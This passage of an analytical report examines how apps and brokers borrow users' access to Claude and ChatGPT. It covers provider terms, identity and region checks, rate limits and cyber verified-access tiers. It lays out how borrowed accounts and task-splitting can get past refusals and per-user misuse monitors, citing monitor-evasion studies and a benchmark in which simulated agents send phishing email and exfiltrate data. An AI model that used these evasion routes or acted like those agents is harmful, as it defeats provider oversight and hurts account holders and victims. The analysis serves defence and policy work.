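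Apps differ in what they do when a subscription's allowance runs out, and in which account they use before then. Alloy's *ChatGPT subscription* tells users to wait or choose a model that they pay for in Alloy credits, and says that the app never switches to those credits by itself. If a user has set up both an API key and a ChatGPT sign-in, Docker's automatic selection picks the key, which costs money per token, while Grida starts new users on a connected subscription. Someone who has both and moves from Grida to Docker could run up a bill while assuming that the subscription covers everything.

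Users sign out of Docker's agent by deleting the file that contains their tokens, but this does not cancel the tokens at OpenAI. A program that had copied the file earlier could keep using the account until the tokens expired or someone revoked them. Docker tells users not to share the file. For a dishonest app, keeping a copy from the start would be the more obvious course.

### Editors that lend a model to their extensions

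In 2024 Microsoft let VS Code extensions, the add-ons that run inside the editor, use the models available to the editor's user. An extension that summarizes code changes, for instance, gets a list of available models from the editor, writes a prompt that includes the changed lines, and passes the prompt to the editor. The editor sends it through the user's GitHub Copilot subscription and returns the answer to the extension.

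The extension never handles the user's credential, so it can't keep using the account after the user uninstalls the extension. This is a considerable improvement on a pasted key. The editor asks the user for consent before an extension first uses Copilot's models, but that consent covers the whole extension, and the user doesn't review each prompt.

The arrangement resembles sampling, except that an extension is a program on the user's computer and can start a request without the model first calling one of its tools. VS Code extensions can also connect to the internet, so one that summarises code changes could add its own prompts and send the answers to its maker. The user would notice little except that their Copilot allowance was shrinking faster.

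GitHub sees the user's Copilot account. The editor can identify which extension made a request and could report this to GitHub, which could then look for extensions whose usage doesn't fit their purpose. As with sampling in VS Code, the company that trained the model may know only that GitHub sent the prompt.

This design does not depend on MCP, so removing sampling would not affect it. A company that makes an MCP server could also offer a VS Code extension and keep running prompts on its users' subscriptions.

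### Shared apps that run on the viewer's account

Claude can write small programs, called artifacts, that run beside the conversation. Users can share them through a link. In June 2025 Anthropic allowed these programs to send prompts to Claude. If someone builds a museum planner as an artifact and shares it, each viewer signs in with their own Claude account, and the planner's prompts count against that viewer's plan. The author pays nothing, however popular the planner becomes, and nobody needs an API key.

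The author, or Claude on the author's behalf, writes most of the prompt in advance. The viewer supplies the rest, such as a city and a date. The author meets the definition of a borrower by writing the request, even if only the viewer reads the answer.

Because Anthropic is both the provider and the host here, it has the author's and viewer's accounts, the program's code and the finished prompt. If the author came from a region that Anthropic does not serve, Anthropic could in principle find out from its own records alone.

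When Anthropic launched the feature, artifacts could not call outside services or store data between sessions. The model's answers therefore stayed with the viewer, and an artifact's author had no obvious way to collect them in large numbers. That barrier would be weaker if an artifact could save text where its author can read it or send text to an outside tool, and authors of useful apps tend to want both features.

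OpenAI had a similar earlier product, custom GPTs, which users could publish from 2023. These are versions of ChatGPT with standing instructions written by the author, and they run on the account of whoever opens them. An author could add "actions" that sent text from the conversation to an outside server, so the model's answers could reach the author much as they reach an MCP server through a tool's arguments. OpenAI's newer Pages, which are shared documents, involve less borrowing of other people's access. Several people can edit the same Page, but each uses their own ChatGPT, and everyone who can view the Page can see what they write.

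### Brokers that bill the user

OpenRouter sells access to models from many providers through a single account with a prepaid balance. An app can send its user to OpenRouter to sign in and approve a connection. OpenRouter then gives the app a key that draws on the user's balance. The user can set a spending limit on the key and delete it without affecting other apps. Puter works similarly.

Of the six designs, this one probably gives the provider the least information. The app writes a prompt and sends it to OpenRouter with the user's OpenRouter key, and OpenRouter normally forwards it with its own credential. The provider then sees OpenRouter as the account holder, rather than the user who pays for the prompt or the company that wrote it.

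OpenRouter knows which user's key an app has used. It also lets apps report a name and web address, which it uses for public rankings of popular apps, but reporting is optional and OpenRouter relies on developers to do it accurately. A provider that wants to know more has to get the information from the broker, by contract or by request.

Some OpenRouter users attach their own API key from a provider. The provider then sees the user's account again, as it would if the user had pasted the key into the app, but the requests pass through OpenRouter first.

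### The six designs compared

A design that protects the user well may still give the provider little information. A broker's key is easy to cap and cancel, but it hides both the user and the app from the provider. VS Code keeps the credential away from extensions, but the model's maker may never learn that an extension was involved. Subscription sharing protects the user and informs the provider reasonably well.

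| Design | Who holds the credential | Who writes the prompt | What the provider can see | Caps | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted API key | App | App | Account or project, and network address | Limits on the account or project | User deletes the key |
| Subscription sharing | Probably the partner app, as a token | Partner app | Account, and very likely the app | Plan allowance and a limit per app; credits need a separate opt-in | User changes which apps may use the plan |
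| Codex sign-in in another app | App, usually on the user's computer | App, unless it runs Codex itself | Account, with an identifier that points to Codex | Plan allowance | Signing out removes the local tokens; revoking them ends access everywhere |
| VS Code extension | Editor | Extension | GitHub sees the Copilot account; the model's maker may see only GitHub | Copilot plan limits | User disables the extension |
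| Claude artifact | Anthropic's own app | Author, with additions by the viewer | Author, viewer, code and prompt | Viewer's plan limits | Viewer stops using the artifact |
| Broker such as OpenRouter | App holds the broker's key; broker holds the provider's | App | Usually only the broker's account | User's balance and an optional limit per key | User deletes the broker's key |

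## What do Anthropic and OpenAI allow, and on what grounds?

Whether an app may use one of these designs depends on the provider's terms. Anthropic and OpenAI differ most over subscriptions. OpenAI lets approved apps run on a subscriber's plan, while Anthropic tells developers to get an API key.

### Anthropic's rule and its exception

Anthropic intends Claude account sign-in for subscribers using Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps. Outside developers may not offer Claude login in their own products, collect or store the credentials of a Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plan, or route requests through those credentials on their users' behalf. Developers building Claude into a product should use an API key or a supported cloud company, such as Amazon or Google. The recipe site therefore could not use Claude plans the way it uses ChatGPT plans.

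Anthropic makes an exception for companies that host Claude Code itself. For example, a company that rents online workspaces to programmers can preinstall Claude Code and let each customer sign in with a Claude subscription. The company must accept Anthropic's commercial terms, leave Claude Code unmodified and keep all of the program's sign-in methods. It may not pay for or resell its customers' usage, and Anthropic bills each customer directly.

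The hosted workspace differs from the forbidden recipe site because Anthropic's own program handles the sign-in and assembles the requests in the workspace, although the hosting company still controls the computer the program runs on. A user might see little difference, since both involve a Claude account and another company's service.

The effect is visible in the code editor Zed, whose *Use an Existing Subscription* lists a direct connection for ChatGPT Plus and Pro but not for Claude Pro and Max. Claude subscribers can use their plans in Zed only by running Claude Code or Claude Agent there.

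### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's rule depends on which company makes the app. A partner OpenAI has accepted may use a person's plan with that person's consent, but OpenAI still bans sharing credentials and reselling access. The resale ban is presumably aimed at people who sell access to their own plans, since a partner may charge for its own service while the user's plan covers the model.

OpenAI's written rules have also changed. In late May 2026, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* prohibited "using ChatGPT to power third-party services". That same month, Zed announced a ChatGPT sign-in that it had developed with OpenAI, even though OpenAI's rules appeared to forbid this. By October, OpenAI had dropped the phrase but left the rest of the list of prohibited uses largely unchanged. The new wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI allows apps like Grida's, which reuse Codex's sign-in without being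 partners.

### How Anthropic's rules changed during 2026

Anthropic's dispute with developers began with OpenClaw, an autonomous open-source agent that takes instructions through chat services such as Discord and Telegram. It became very popular in early 2026, and many people ran it day and night on Claude subscriptions. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026, roughly "Anthropic offers free agent credits, then backs out two hours later") that Anthropic first changed a server setting, which stopped OpenClaw and several similar tools from working, and that in mid-February it revised its terms to limit account sign-in to Claude Code and Claude.ai.

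On April 4, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw and other outside agents. Claude remained available in OpenClaw (VentureBeat, 2026) to users who paid by the token, either with an API key or through "extra usage" added to their subscription. Anthropic also offered subscribers a one-time credit, which they could claim from April 3 to April 17 and spend on Anthropic's or third-party products.

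On May 13, Anthropic announced that automated use would get a separate monthly credit from June 15. As gihyo.jp (2026) reported, the credit would cover four things:

- the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents
- `claude -p`, a command that runs Claude Code without a conversation
- Claude Code's integration with GitHub Actions, which automates software tasks
- third-party apps built on the Agent SDK

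The credit was $20 a month for Pro subscribers and $100 or $200 for Max subscribers, depending on the plan. According to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*, usage would count against the credit at full API prices, and unused credit would expire at the end of the billing cycle.

Anthropic paused the new billing on June 15, about two hours after saying that it had started, according to 凤凰网科技. In a note from that day in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), Anthropic tells subscribers that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits".

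On October 7, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers have to use the credits with an API key from their own linked account on Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, so the change did not open Claude subscriptions to outside apps. Anthropic says nothing changes for people who sign in with their plan. A Max subscriber could presumably paste the key into an outside app and let the credits cover its requests, but this is the pasted-key design and gives the app no access to the plan itself.

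The table shows what these changes meant for a hypothetical Pro subscriber who pays $20 a month and runs an outside agent whose usage would cost $200 a month at API prices. This much usage is assumed to have fitted within the plan's original limits.

| Period | What pays for the agent | Subscriber's monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the restrictions | The plan | $20 |
| From April 4 | Extra usage or an API key | $220 |
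| Under the plan announced in May | A $20 credit, then extra usage | $200 |
| After the June 15 pause | The plan, or extra usage if the April restriction still applies to the agent | $20 or $220 |
| From October 7 | As in June, because Pro did not gain API credits | $20 or $220 |

### Why Anthropic's two pages seem to disagree

The last two rows are uncertain because Anthropic's June note says that third-party apps draw on subscription limits, while its legal page bars third-party developers from routing requests through subscription credentials.

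The support page mostly explains how Anthropic counts usage, and the legal page mostly explains what developers may build. If a subscriber uses the Agent SDK to write a script that sorts their own email, the script's usage counts against their plan. This seems to be permitted, since Anthropic says that its advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" of Claude Code and the Agent SDK. If the subscriber then turns the script into a product and lets customers sign in with their own Claude accounts, the subscriber breaks the rule for developers. Anthropic's systems might still count each customer's usage against that customer's plan, but this would not make the product permitted.

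In July, however, the developer's blog Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted a warning from Pi, a coding agent with Claude login built in, that Anthropic bills outside tools by the token and does not count them against plan limits. This contradicts the June note. One possible explanation is that the note concerns apps built on the Agent SDK, the subject of the paused change, while the April restriction still applied to tools like Pi that run their own software. Anthropic's notes do not make this distinction.

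The October update refers only to the Agent SDK and `claude -p`, so the mention of third-party apps may be left over from June. A developer would be unwise to rely on that mention, because the legal page states the prohibition directly and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce it without notice.

### Flat prices, capacity and caching

Anthropic's public reasons for the restrictions were mostly about cost. VentureBeat reported that some subscribers paid $20 to $200 a month but used tokens worth hundreds or even thousands of dollars more than that through OpenClaw and similar agents. An agent can keep sending requests all night, without the breaks people take to read, sleep and do other things.

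The company also had limited computing capacity. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic said these agents put an "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. The site also cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw, but it doesn't name its source or say how many used Claude. In May, VentureBeat wrote that demand from agents was growing faster than Anthropic could meet it, even though it had gained access to a data centre with more than 220,000 AI chips.

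A more technical reason was caching. An agent works in many steps and typically sends the model the whole conversation so far at each one. If the text begins the same way as before, the provider can reuse its earlier processing. Anthropic's own tools are built to take advantage of this, but outside tools often weren't. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said such services were "really hard for us to do sustainably".

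In OpenAI's Office add-ins, GPT-6 Astra uses 250 credits per million tokens of new input but only 25 per million tokens of cached input. A step that resends 100,000 tokens would therefore use 25 credits without caching and 2.5 with it, and the savings add up over a task with hundreds of steps.

Still, caching can't be the whole explanation. The May plan would also have moved `claude -p` and the GitHub integration, both Anthropic's own software, onto the separate credit. Like OpenClaw, they can run without a person present. This suggests that the main problem was automated use at a flat price, and that poor caching made it worse.

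OpenAI could run into the same problem. Manifest, a software company, asked whether OpenAI would keep paying if outside tools grew from 10% of Codex traffic to 50%, both hypothetical figures. Subscription sharing limits OpenAI's potential costs because apps draw on an allowance that OpenAI sets. In late September, around the time it launched sharing, OpenAI reduced the allowance for new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan without lowering the price. It attributed the reduction to the increasing efficiency of its models and did not mention partner apps.

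OpenAI also has commercial reasons to be more welcoming. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presented the company's announcements as part of a "commitment to an open ecosystem". OpenAI has a particular interest in OpenClaw, whose creator, Peter Steinberger, joined the company in February. The Next Web reported that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation with OpenAI's continued support and funding. Letting ChatGPT subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw could also attract people whom Anthropic had just turned away.

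### Has either company given misuse as a reason?

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly cited misuse or identity checks as reasons for its rule on outside apps. On its legal page, it describes what account sign-in is for and what developers may not do, but gives no safety reason for the ban. It did defend its ban on companies owned by entities in unsupported regions partly on security grounds, so its silence here is some evidence that safety was not the main motive.

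The May plan is stronger evidence. Under it, Anthropic was willing to let third-party apps built on the Agent SDK use their customers' Claude logins, as long as the usage counted at API prices. If its main worry had been not knowing who was behind these apps, charging more would not have solved the problem.

Anthropic's rules against misuse apply no matter how a person reaches the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective November 12, is meant to prevent real-world harm and applies to everyone who submits inputs, including developers with API keys and people who use other companies' products built on Claude. Someone using borrowed access who writes a harmful prompt would break this policy whether the request went through a subscription, an API key or a cloud company.

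OpenAI has given misuse as a reason for banning account sharing. A similar argument could apply to apps, because an app also lets another party write requests through the account. OpenAI does not make that argument in its public explanation of subscription sharing, and it doesn't cite identity checks as a reason for limiting the number of partners.

A rule adopted for other reasons can still help with safety. Requiring developers to get their own API keys makes them Anthropic's customers, and selecting partners lets OpenAI examine them first. But if cost is the only reason for a rule, the company may drop the rule once it finds a way to charge.

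### Lock-in and unstable rules

Many developers object that Anthropic's rule ties a cheaper subscription to software they would not otherwise choose. One of them, writing in Invidious Musings, prefers OpenCode, a rival coding agent, but cannot use a Claude subscription with it, and argues that this lets Anthropic keep customers even if its own tools fall behind. Anthropic essentially answers that subscribers get a low price for using its own apps, and that they can use Claude in other software with an API key.

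The May plan also drew complaints about price. Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber, told people who used outside tools with Claude subscriptions that the change would cut their usage by a factor of 25. For a Pro subscriber with a $20 credit, this implies the plan had been providing about $500 of usage. That is plausible for a heavy user given the amounts VentureBeat reported, but most subscribers probably used far less. Lydia Hallie of Anthropic replied that "you don't pay extra" because the subscription price stayed the same. The Decoder called this only half the story, since automated use had previously counted against the much more generous plan limits.

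Frequent changes also make it hard for developers to plan. A developer who spent May adapting an app to the new credit would have seen Anthropic withdraw it on the day it was due to start. When Anthropic paused the change, it said it was looking for another way to let subscribers use agents, according to 凤凰网科技. That gave developers nothing definite to build on.

Zed thanked OpenAI in May for continuing to support subscriptions in outside tools "even as others move toward usage-based billing". But relying on OpenAI is also risky. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, reported that OpenAI would end the code editor Cursor's direct access to its models on November 12, after SpaceX acquired Cursor. IDC saw this as a competitive move that would strengthen Codex.

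Cursor's users could keep using supported OpenAI models with their own API keys. Cursor can therefore still write prompts for models that OpenAI no longer sells to it directly. This technically meets the definition of capability laundering, even though OpenAI knows about the arrangement and allows it. OpenAI apparently wanted to end its commercial relationship with Cursor without stopping Cursor's customers from using OpenAI models in Cursor.

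## Which provider checks does borrowed access weaken?

Besides setting terms, a provider checks its accounts and the requests they send. Borrowing weakens the checks that rely on the account holder's identity, because the borrower is someone else, but the provider still receives the full text of the borrower's requests.

| Check | Fact it relies on | Effect of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who the account holder is | The account holder passes, and nobody checks the borrower |
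| Region | Where the account holder is | The borrower may be somewhere else |
| Ownership | Who owns the customer | The check misses the company behind the app |
| Rate limit | How much one account uses | The borrower can add up small amounts from many accounts |
| Behavioural monitoring | How one account's use changes | Each account may change very little |
| Refusals and content classifiers | What the text says | They still apply, though some accounts have looser settings |

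### Identity, region and ownership

Anthropic's identity check can include a live selfie. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* explains that the selfie is meant to confirm that the person presenting the document is the account holder. This makes it harder to open an account with a stolen passport, but it can't show whether a travel tool sends a prompt through the account an hour later.

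A stronger login has the same limitation. OpenAI requires individuals in its cybersecurity programme to use a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the identity check, which links a real person to an account, from the key, which protects that account at later logins. Together they make account theft much harder, but they do little to prevent lending, because the rightful user signs in with their own key and then lets an app send prompts.

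Region rules also apply to the customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require a business and its users to follow the company's policy on supported countries, and Anthropic requires the same of consumers. A provider can check a request's network address against these rules. But if a user in Lyon connects the museum tool to a desktop chat client, the tool's prompts reach the provider from Lyon, wherever the tool's maker is.

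Ownership is difficult to check even for direct customers. Anthropic asks organisations for a legal name, an address and a registration number. The list doesn't include the owners, so Anthropic would have to find them elsewhere. When a company borrows access through its users, Anthropic may not have a company name to look up.

### How small shares of a rate limit add up

If *n* accounts each have a limit of *L* requests per period and each lends a fraction *f* of it to the same borrower, the borrower gets *nfL* requests per period.

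With 2,000 accounts, 5% lent and a limit of 100, this comes to:

2,000 × 0.05 × 100 = 10,000 requests per period

An account of the borrower's own would allow 100 requests, so borrowing provides 100 times as many. Each lender gives up only five.

The multiple is *nf*, so it doesn't depend on the limit. If the provider halved everyone's limit, the borrower would get 5,000 requests, which is still 100 times what one account allows. To hold the borrower to one account's worth, the provider would have to allow each lender only one borrowed request every 20 periods. It could enforce that only if it could tell borrowed requests from the lenders' own.

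An alarm for unusual activity on one account would probably not help either, because the daily usage of someone who sends 20 prompts one day and 60 the next already varies by much more than five prompts.

If the provider records which app sent each request, it can add up the app's usage across all 2,000 accounts, see the full 10,000, and set a limit for the app. OpenAI could very likely do this for subscription sharing, but a total for Codex's identifier would combine Codex's own usage with that of every app that reuses its sign-in.

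A large total is not evidence of laundering, because 2,000 visitors to the recipe site who each press "summarise" five times also produce 10,000 requests. To detect laundering, the provider would still need to know who runs the site and what happens to the answers.

### Finding accounts that work for the same borrower

A provider with no app name to go by can look for accounts whose prompts have something in common. Khilar (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* by adding 50 accounts to real chat logs and trying to detect them from their prompts alone. Each account was collecting answers for distillation and was about as active as an ordinary user.

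Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar prompts caught campaigns built from standard datasets in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Those results come from 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design the monitor. When the accounts also sent ordinary prompts as cover, an improved version caught the campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks.

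Borrowed accounts would probably be harder to find, because the account holders' own prompts provide cover. If someone sends 45 prompts and a third party unknowingly gets five more through them, 90% of the account's prompts are genuine. Borrowed accounts could also be a much smaller share of all accounts than the campaigns in Khilar's tests, which made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When campaigns made up 2.5% or less, no detector was reliable and also produced few false alarms. At a provider with a million active accounts, 2,000 lenders would be 0.2%.

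Campaigns that evaded detection produced less useful training data, though. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign and measured how much it improved at maths problems. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one did. A company that wants answers for distillation therefore has a reason to send prompts that detectors can catch. A borrower that only passes on its own customers' requests doesn't face this trade-off, and Khilar warns that it may be impossible to detect from prompts alone.

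The timing of requests can also suggest that one operator controls many accounts. Software that spreads work over many accounts needs a rule for choosing the next account, and *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows that such rules leave patterns in a provider's logs. In one example, eight programs share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and the number varies much less than it would if 40 unrelated people were using them.

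Khilar measured the method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen group member above a randomly chosen outsider. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For several common rules, the method scored 0.92 to 1.00 in finding the rest of a group within 20 minutes, starting from a fifth of its accounts.

The writing tool from the first section might leave this kind of pattern if it stored its visitors' keys and used them to run its own list of prompts. The method would be less useful for sampling, because a server now has to wait for a host's call, so the timing would largely follow the users' activity. Shared timing can also be innocent, as when a company spreads its own work over several keys.

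### Refusals still apply to borrowed requests

Refusals and content classifiers work on the text, so they apply no matter who wrote it. OpenAI describes two layers for cybersecurity. A system can block, slow or reroute a request, and the model itself can decline it. If a borrower asks for malware through a retired teacher's ordinary account, both layers work as they would if the teacher had asked.

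The penalty, however, falls on the account holder. Anthropic may ban an account for repeatedly breaking its usage policy. The teacher would then lose access to Claude because of prompts someone else wrote, while a borrower with 2,000 accounts would lose only one.

A borrower can still get past these text-based checks if the provider has given the account looser safeguards, or if the borrower splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

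### Why a vetted user's session is worth more

A verified-access tier gives vetted customers answers that the provider would refuse to others. Such tiers are most common in cybersecurity, where a defender testing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it may ask the same question. OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April the company was focusing less on restricting models and more on verifying users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

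OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, and access to specialised cybersecurity models |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as malware analysis |
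| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |

Restricted access can spread quickly, as it has with Anthropic's Mythos models. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An independent researcher with a Pro plan can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access, but needs usage credits to run it.

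Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to the public with stronger safeguards. A borrower who gets into a Mythos session can therefore get answers that Fable would block or limit. For other work the gain is small. On one scientific benchmark, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable. On two cybersecurity benchmarks, it reports 76.3% and 89.6% for Mythos but no scores for Fable, so the size of the gap is not public.

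Vetted accounts are an exception to the rule that refusals depend only on the text of a request. A model might refuse to write a working exploit for an ordinary account but write it for a vetted one. Someone who borrows the vetted account therefore benefits from a background check that someone else passed. This benefit is limited, because Anthropic's cybersecurity programme leaves its biology safeguards unchanged.

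#### Settings that limit what a borrower gets

In OpenAI's programme, refusals are reduced only after an approved user or their administrator turns Daybreak on, and the setting is off by default in the Codex app. A third party's request sent through an approved account would therefore get standard treatment unless someone had enabled the setting. Anthropic turns access on automatically for approved Pro, Max, Ultra and Team accounts, so an app that managed to send prompts through one of them would presumably benefit without the user doing anything further.

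Anthropic is also phasing out credentials that are easy to copy. Defense Access currently allows API keys on Claude Console only if they expire within seven days, and will ban them there from December 15. The two higher tiers already require organisations to turn them off. Without API keys, the pasted-key design doesn't work. The higher tiers also require controls on outgoing network traffic, which could stop an unapproved tool from sending answers to its maker.

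Anthropic keeps data from Mythos sessions for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that one purpose is to catch abuse spread over several requests. Investigators can examine the records later, but the records carry the account holder's name even when someone else used the account.

#### What the terms say about sharing

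OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from sharing or selling their access, and from using it to serve outside customers. The ban covers passing requests through for someone else and building Daybreak into a product for external users. Companies that want to serve outside customers have to use a separate partner programme.

Anthropic also limits vetted firms to internal use by default, but it has two approved forms of external use. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and review the results, and customers receive only the finished work. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write prompts. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

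Under these rules, a penetration-testing firm can sell a report based on Claude's work, but it can't let a client type questions into its Claude session.

OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models on third-party platforms because it knows less there about who is making a request and why, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

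### Splitting a task into harmless-looking requests

A person can sometimes get help with a harmful task by asking for parts of it that seem innocent. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied a version that uses two models. A frontier model does the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards does the easy but harmful part.

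In one experiment, the frontier model wrote a secure program and the weaker model added a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Claude never had to produce anything harmful, so better refusals would not have prevented this misuse. GPT-4 judged the results, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security experts would have been more reliable.

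*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test of 50 biology questions that weak models tended to get wrong and safety-trained models usually refused. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly, mostly because it refused. When the attacker split each question into smaller ones and used a weaker model to combine the answers, the figure rose to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses account for some of that figure.

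| Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct when split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Splitting helped most with the models that refused most often and added little for o3-mini, which already answered most of the questions. All four models are now old, so the figures illustrate the method better than they measure current risk.

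#### What monitoring one user can catch

Checking prompts individually worked poorly against split tasks. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a standard safety classifier had an AUC of 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Training it on examples of the attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

They then tried keeping a list of each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30, and asking a model to judge the list as a whole. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for separate prompts to 0.86 for the list. A smaller model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Attackers could still make the monitor much less accurate by mixing in many harmless prompts.

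This defence assumes that the provider can connect all of a person's requests. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use several accounts, but say that opening them takes money and effort and may itself look suspicious. Borrowing removes much of that expense and effort because the account holders have already signed up, paid and, in some cases, shown identification. If a borrower split a task among ten of them, each user's list would contain only a small part of it.

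#### Catching a split task in time

Newer monitors do better when they have the whole record. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. Their monitors judged the agent's actions and reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks.

The monitors were also tested on whether their first warning came at a useful time. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. A warning at message 1 would interrupt work that still looked innocent, and one at message 71 would come too late. Most of the monitors could tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones, but all were poor at giving the first warning after the agent committed to harm and before it completed the task.

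A model generated these transcripts and simulated the tools, so results on real misuse may differ. Each transcript was also complete, which matters more for borrowed access. If a tool spread the same steps over several users' accounts, its maker would have the full sequence, but the provider would have to work out which fragments belonged together.

### When would a new account or an open model do just as well?

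For many borrowers, borrowed access adds little risk, because a person whom the provider refuses can open another account or download an open-weight model, whose files are public. The recipe site could buy its summaries, and the fifteen-year-old using a parent's Claude account for an essay could get similar help from a free model.

The 2024 experiment offers some support for the idea that borrowing a frontier model may not add much if a free model can already do the job. Mixtral 8x7B, one of the better free models tested, wrote flawed programs successfully 25% of the time without help and only 31% of the time with help from Claude 3 Opus. But the pattern was not consistent, as Mistral 7B also began at about 24% and reached 50% with Claude's help.

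The objection is weaker for tasks that free models can't yet do. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed proprietary ones by at least six months, and note that the gap was closing. A few months can matter in cybersecurity, where defenders need time to find and fix flaws. Once a comparable open model appears, the borrower's advantage shrinks, although the provider may still offer faster hardware or better tools.

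An open model is also a poor substitute when the borrower wants to copy a particular frontier model by distillation. Companies that Anthropic now excludes appear to value its models. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that when Anthropic announced its ownership rule in September 2025, an executive said the lost sales would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Those companies presumably could have used other models but still paid for Claude, though not necessarily for distillation.

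Someone who needs a few answers could often get them from a new account, but someone who needs millions would need many accounts and would have to keep replacing them. Khilar cites a provider's report that it often bans distillation accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. Borrowed accounts have real owners and a history of ordinary use, which probably makes a provider more reluctant to close them quickly.

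A new account can't use restricted capabilities without approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and individuals mainly need to provide identification and describe their security work. Someone with a plausible story might find it easier to apply than to borrow access. Red Team Access is much harder to get. A small testing firm without industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Borrowing is therefore most useful to someone who could not meet these requirements and wants help that open models can't provide, but relatively few accounts have Red Team Access to lend.

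## What misuse of other people's access has been documented?

Most documented misuse involved stolen credentials or accounts opened under false names. Much less is known about apps that abused a real customer's permission. This misuse is harder to notice because no victim reports a theft and no fake account appears in the provider's records.

### Stolen Claude sessions

In 2026 Anthropic signed some Claude users out of their accounts because someone else was using their login sessions. The sessions came from infostealers, malware that copies passwords and login cookies from infected computers. SecurityWeek listed several that Anthropic had identified, including Vidar, Lumma and RedLine on Windows and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. None of them was specific to Claude. Security Affairs' *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* quotes a notice in which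 Anthropic told users that a bad actor had "started picking the Claude sessions out of what it collected".

Two-factor login doesn't prevent session theft. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* explains that the second factor protects the login itself, but afterwards the site relies on a cookie, and anyone with a copy of it counts as logged in. Anthropic cancelled the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It also warned users that the malware was still on their computers, where it could presumably copy the next session too.

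Some users noticed their usage limits refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude. Anthropic found the thefts through suspicious account activity, according to Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts*, which adds that the number of affected users is unknown. It is also unclear who received Claude's answers.

Stolen sessions for AI services are easy to find. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined infostealer data from 5,871 infected computers, a free sample released on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. The sample contained 561 different Anthropic session tokens, 164 of which had not expired. Okta also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

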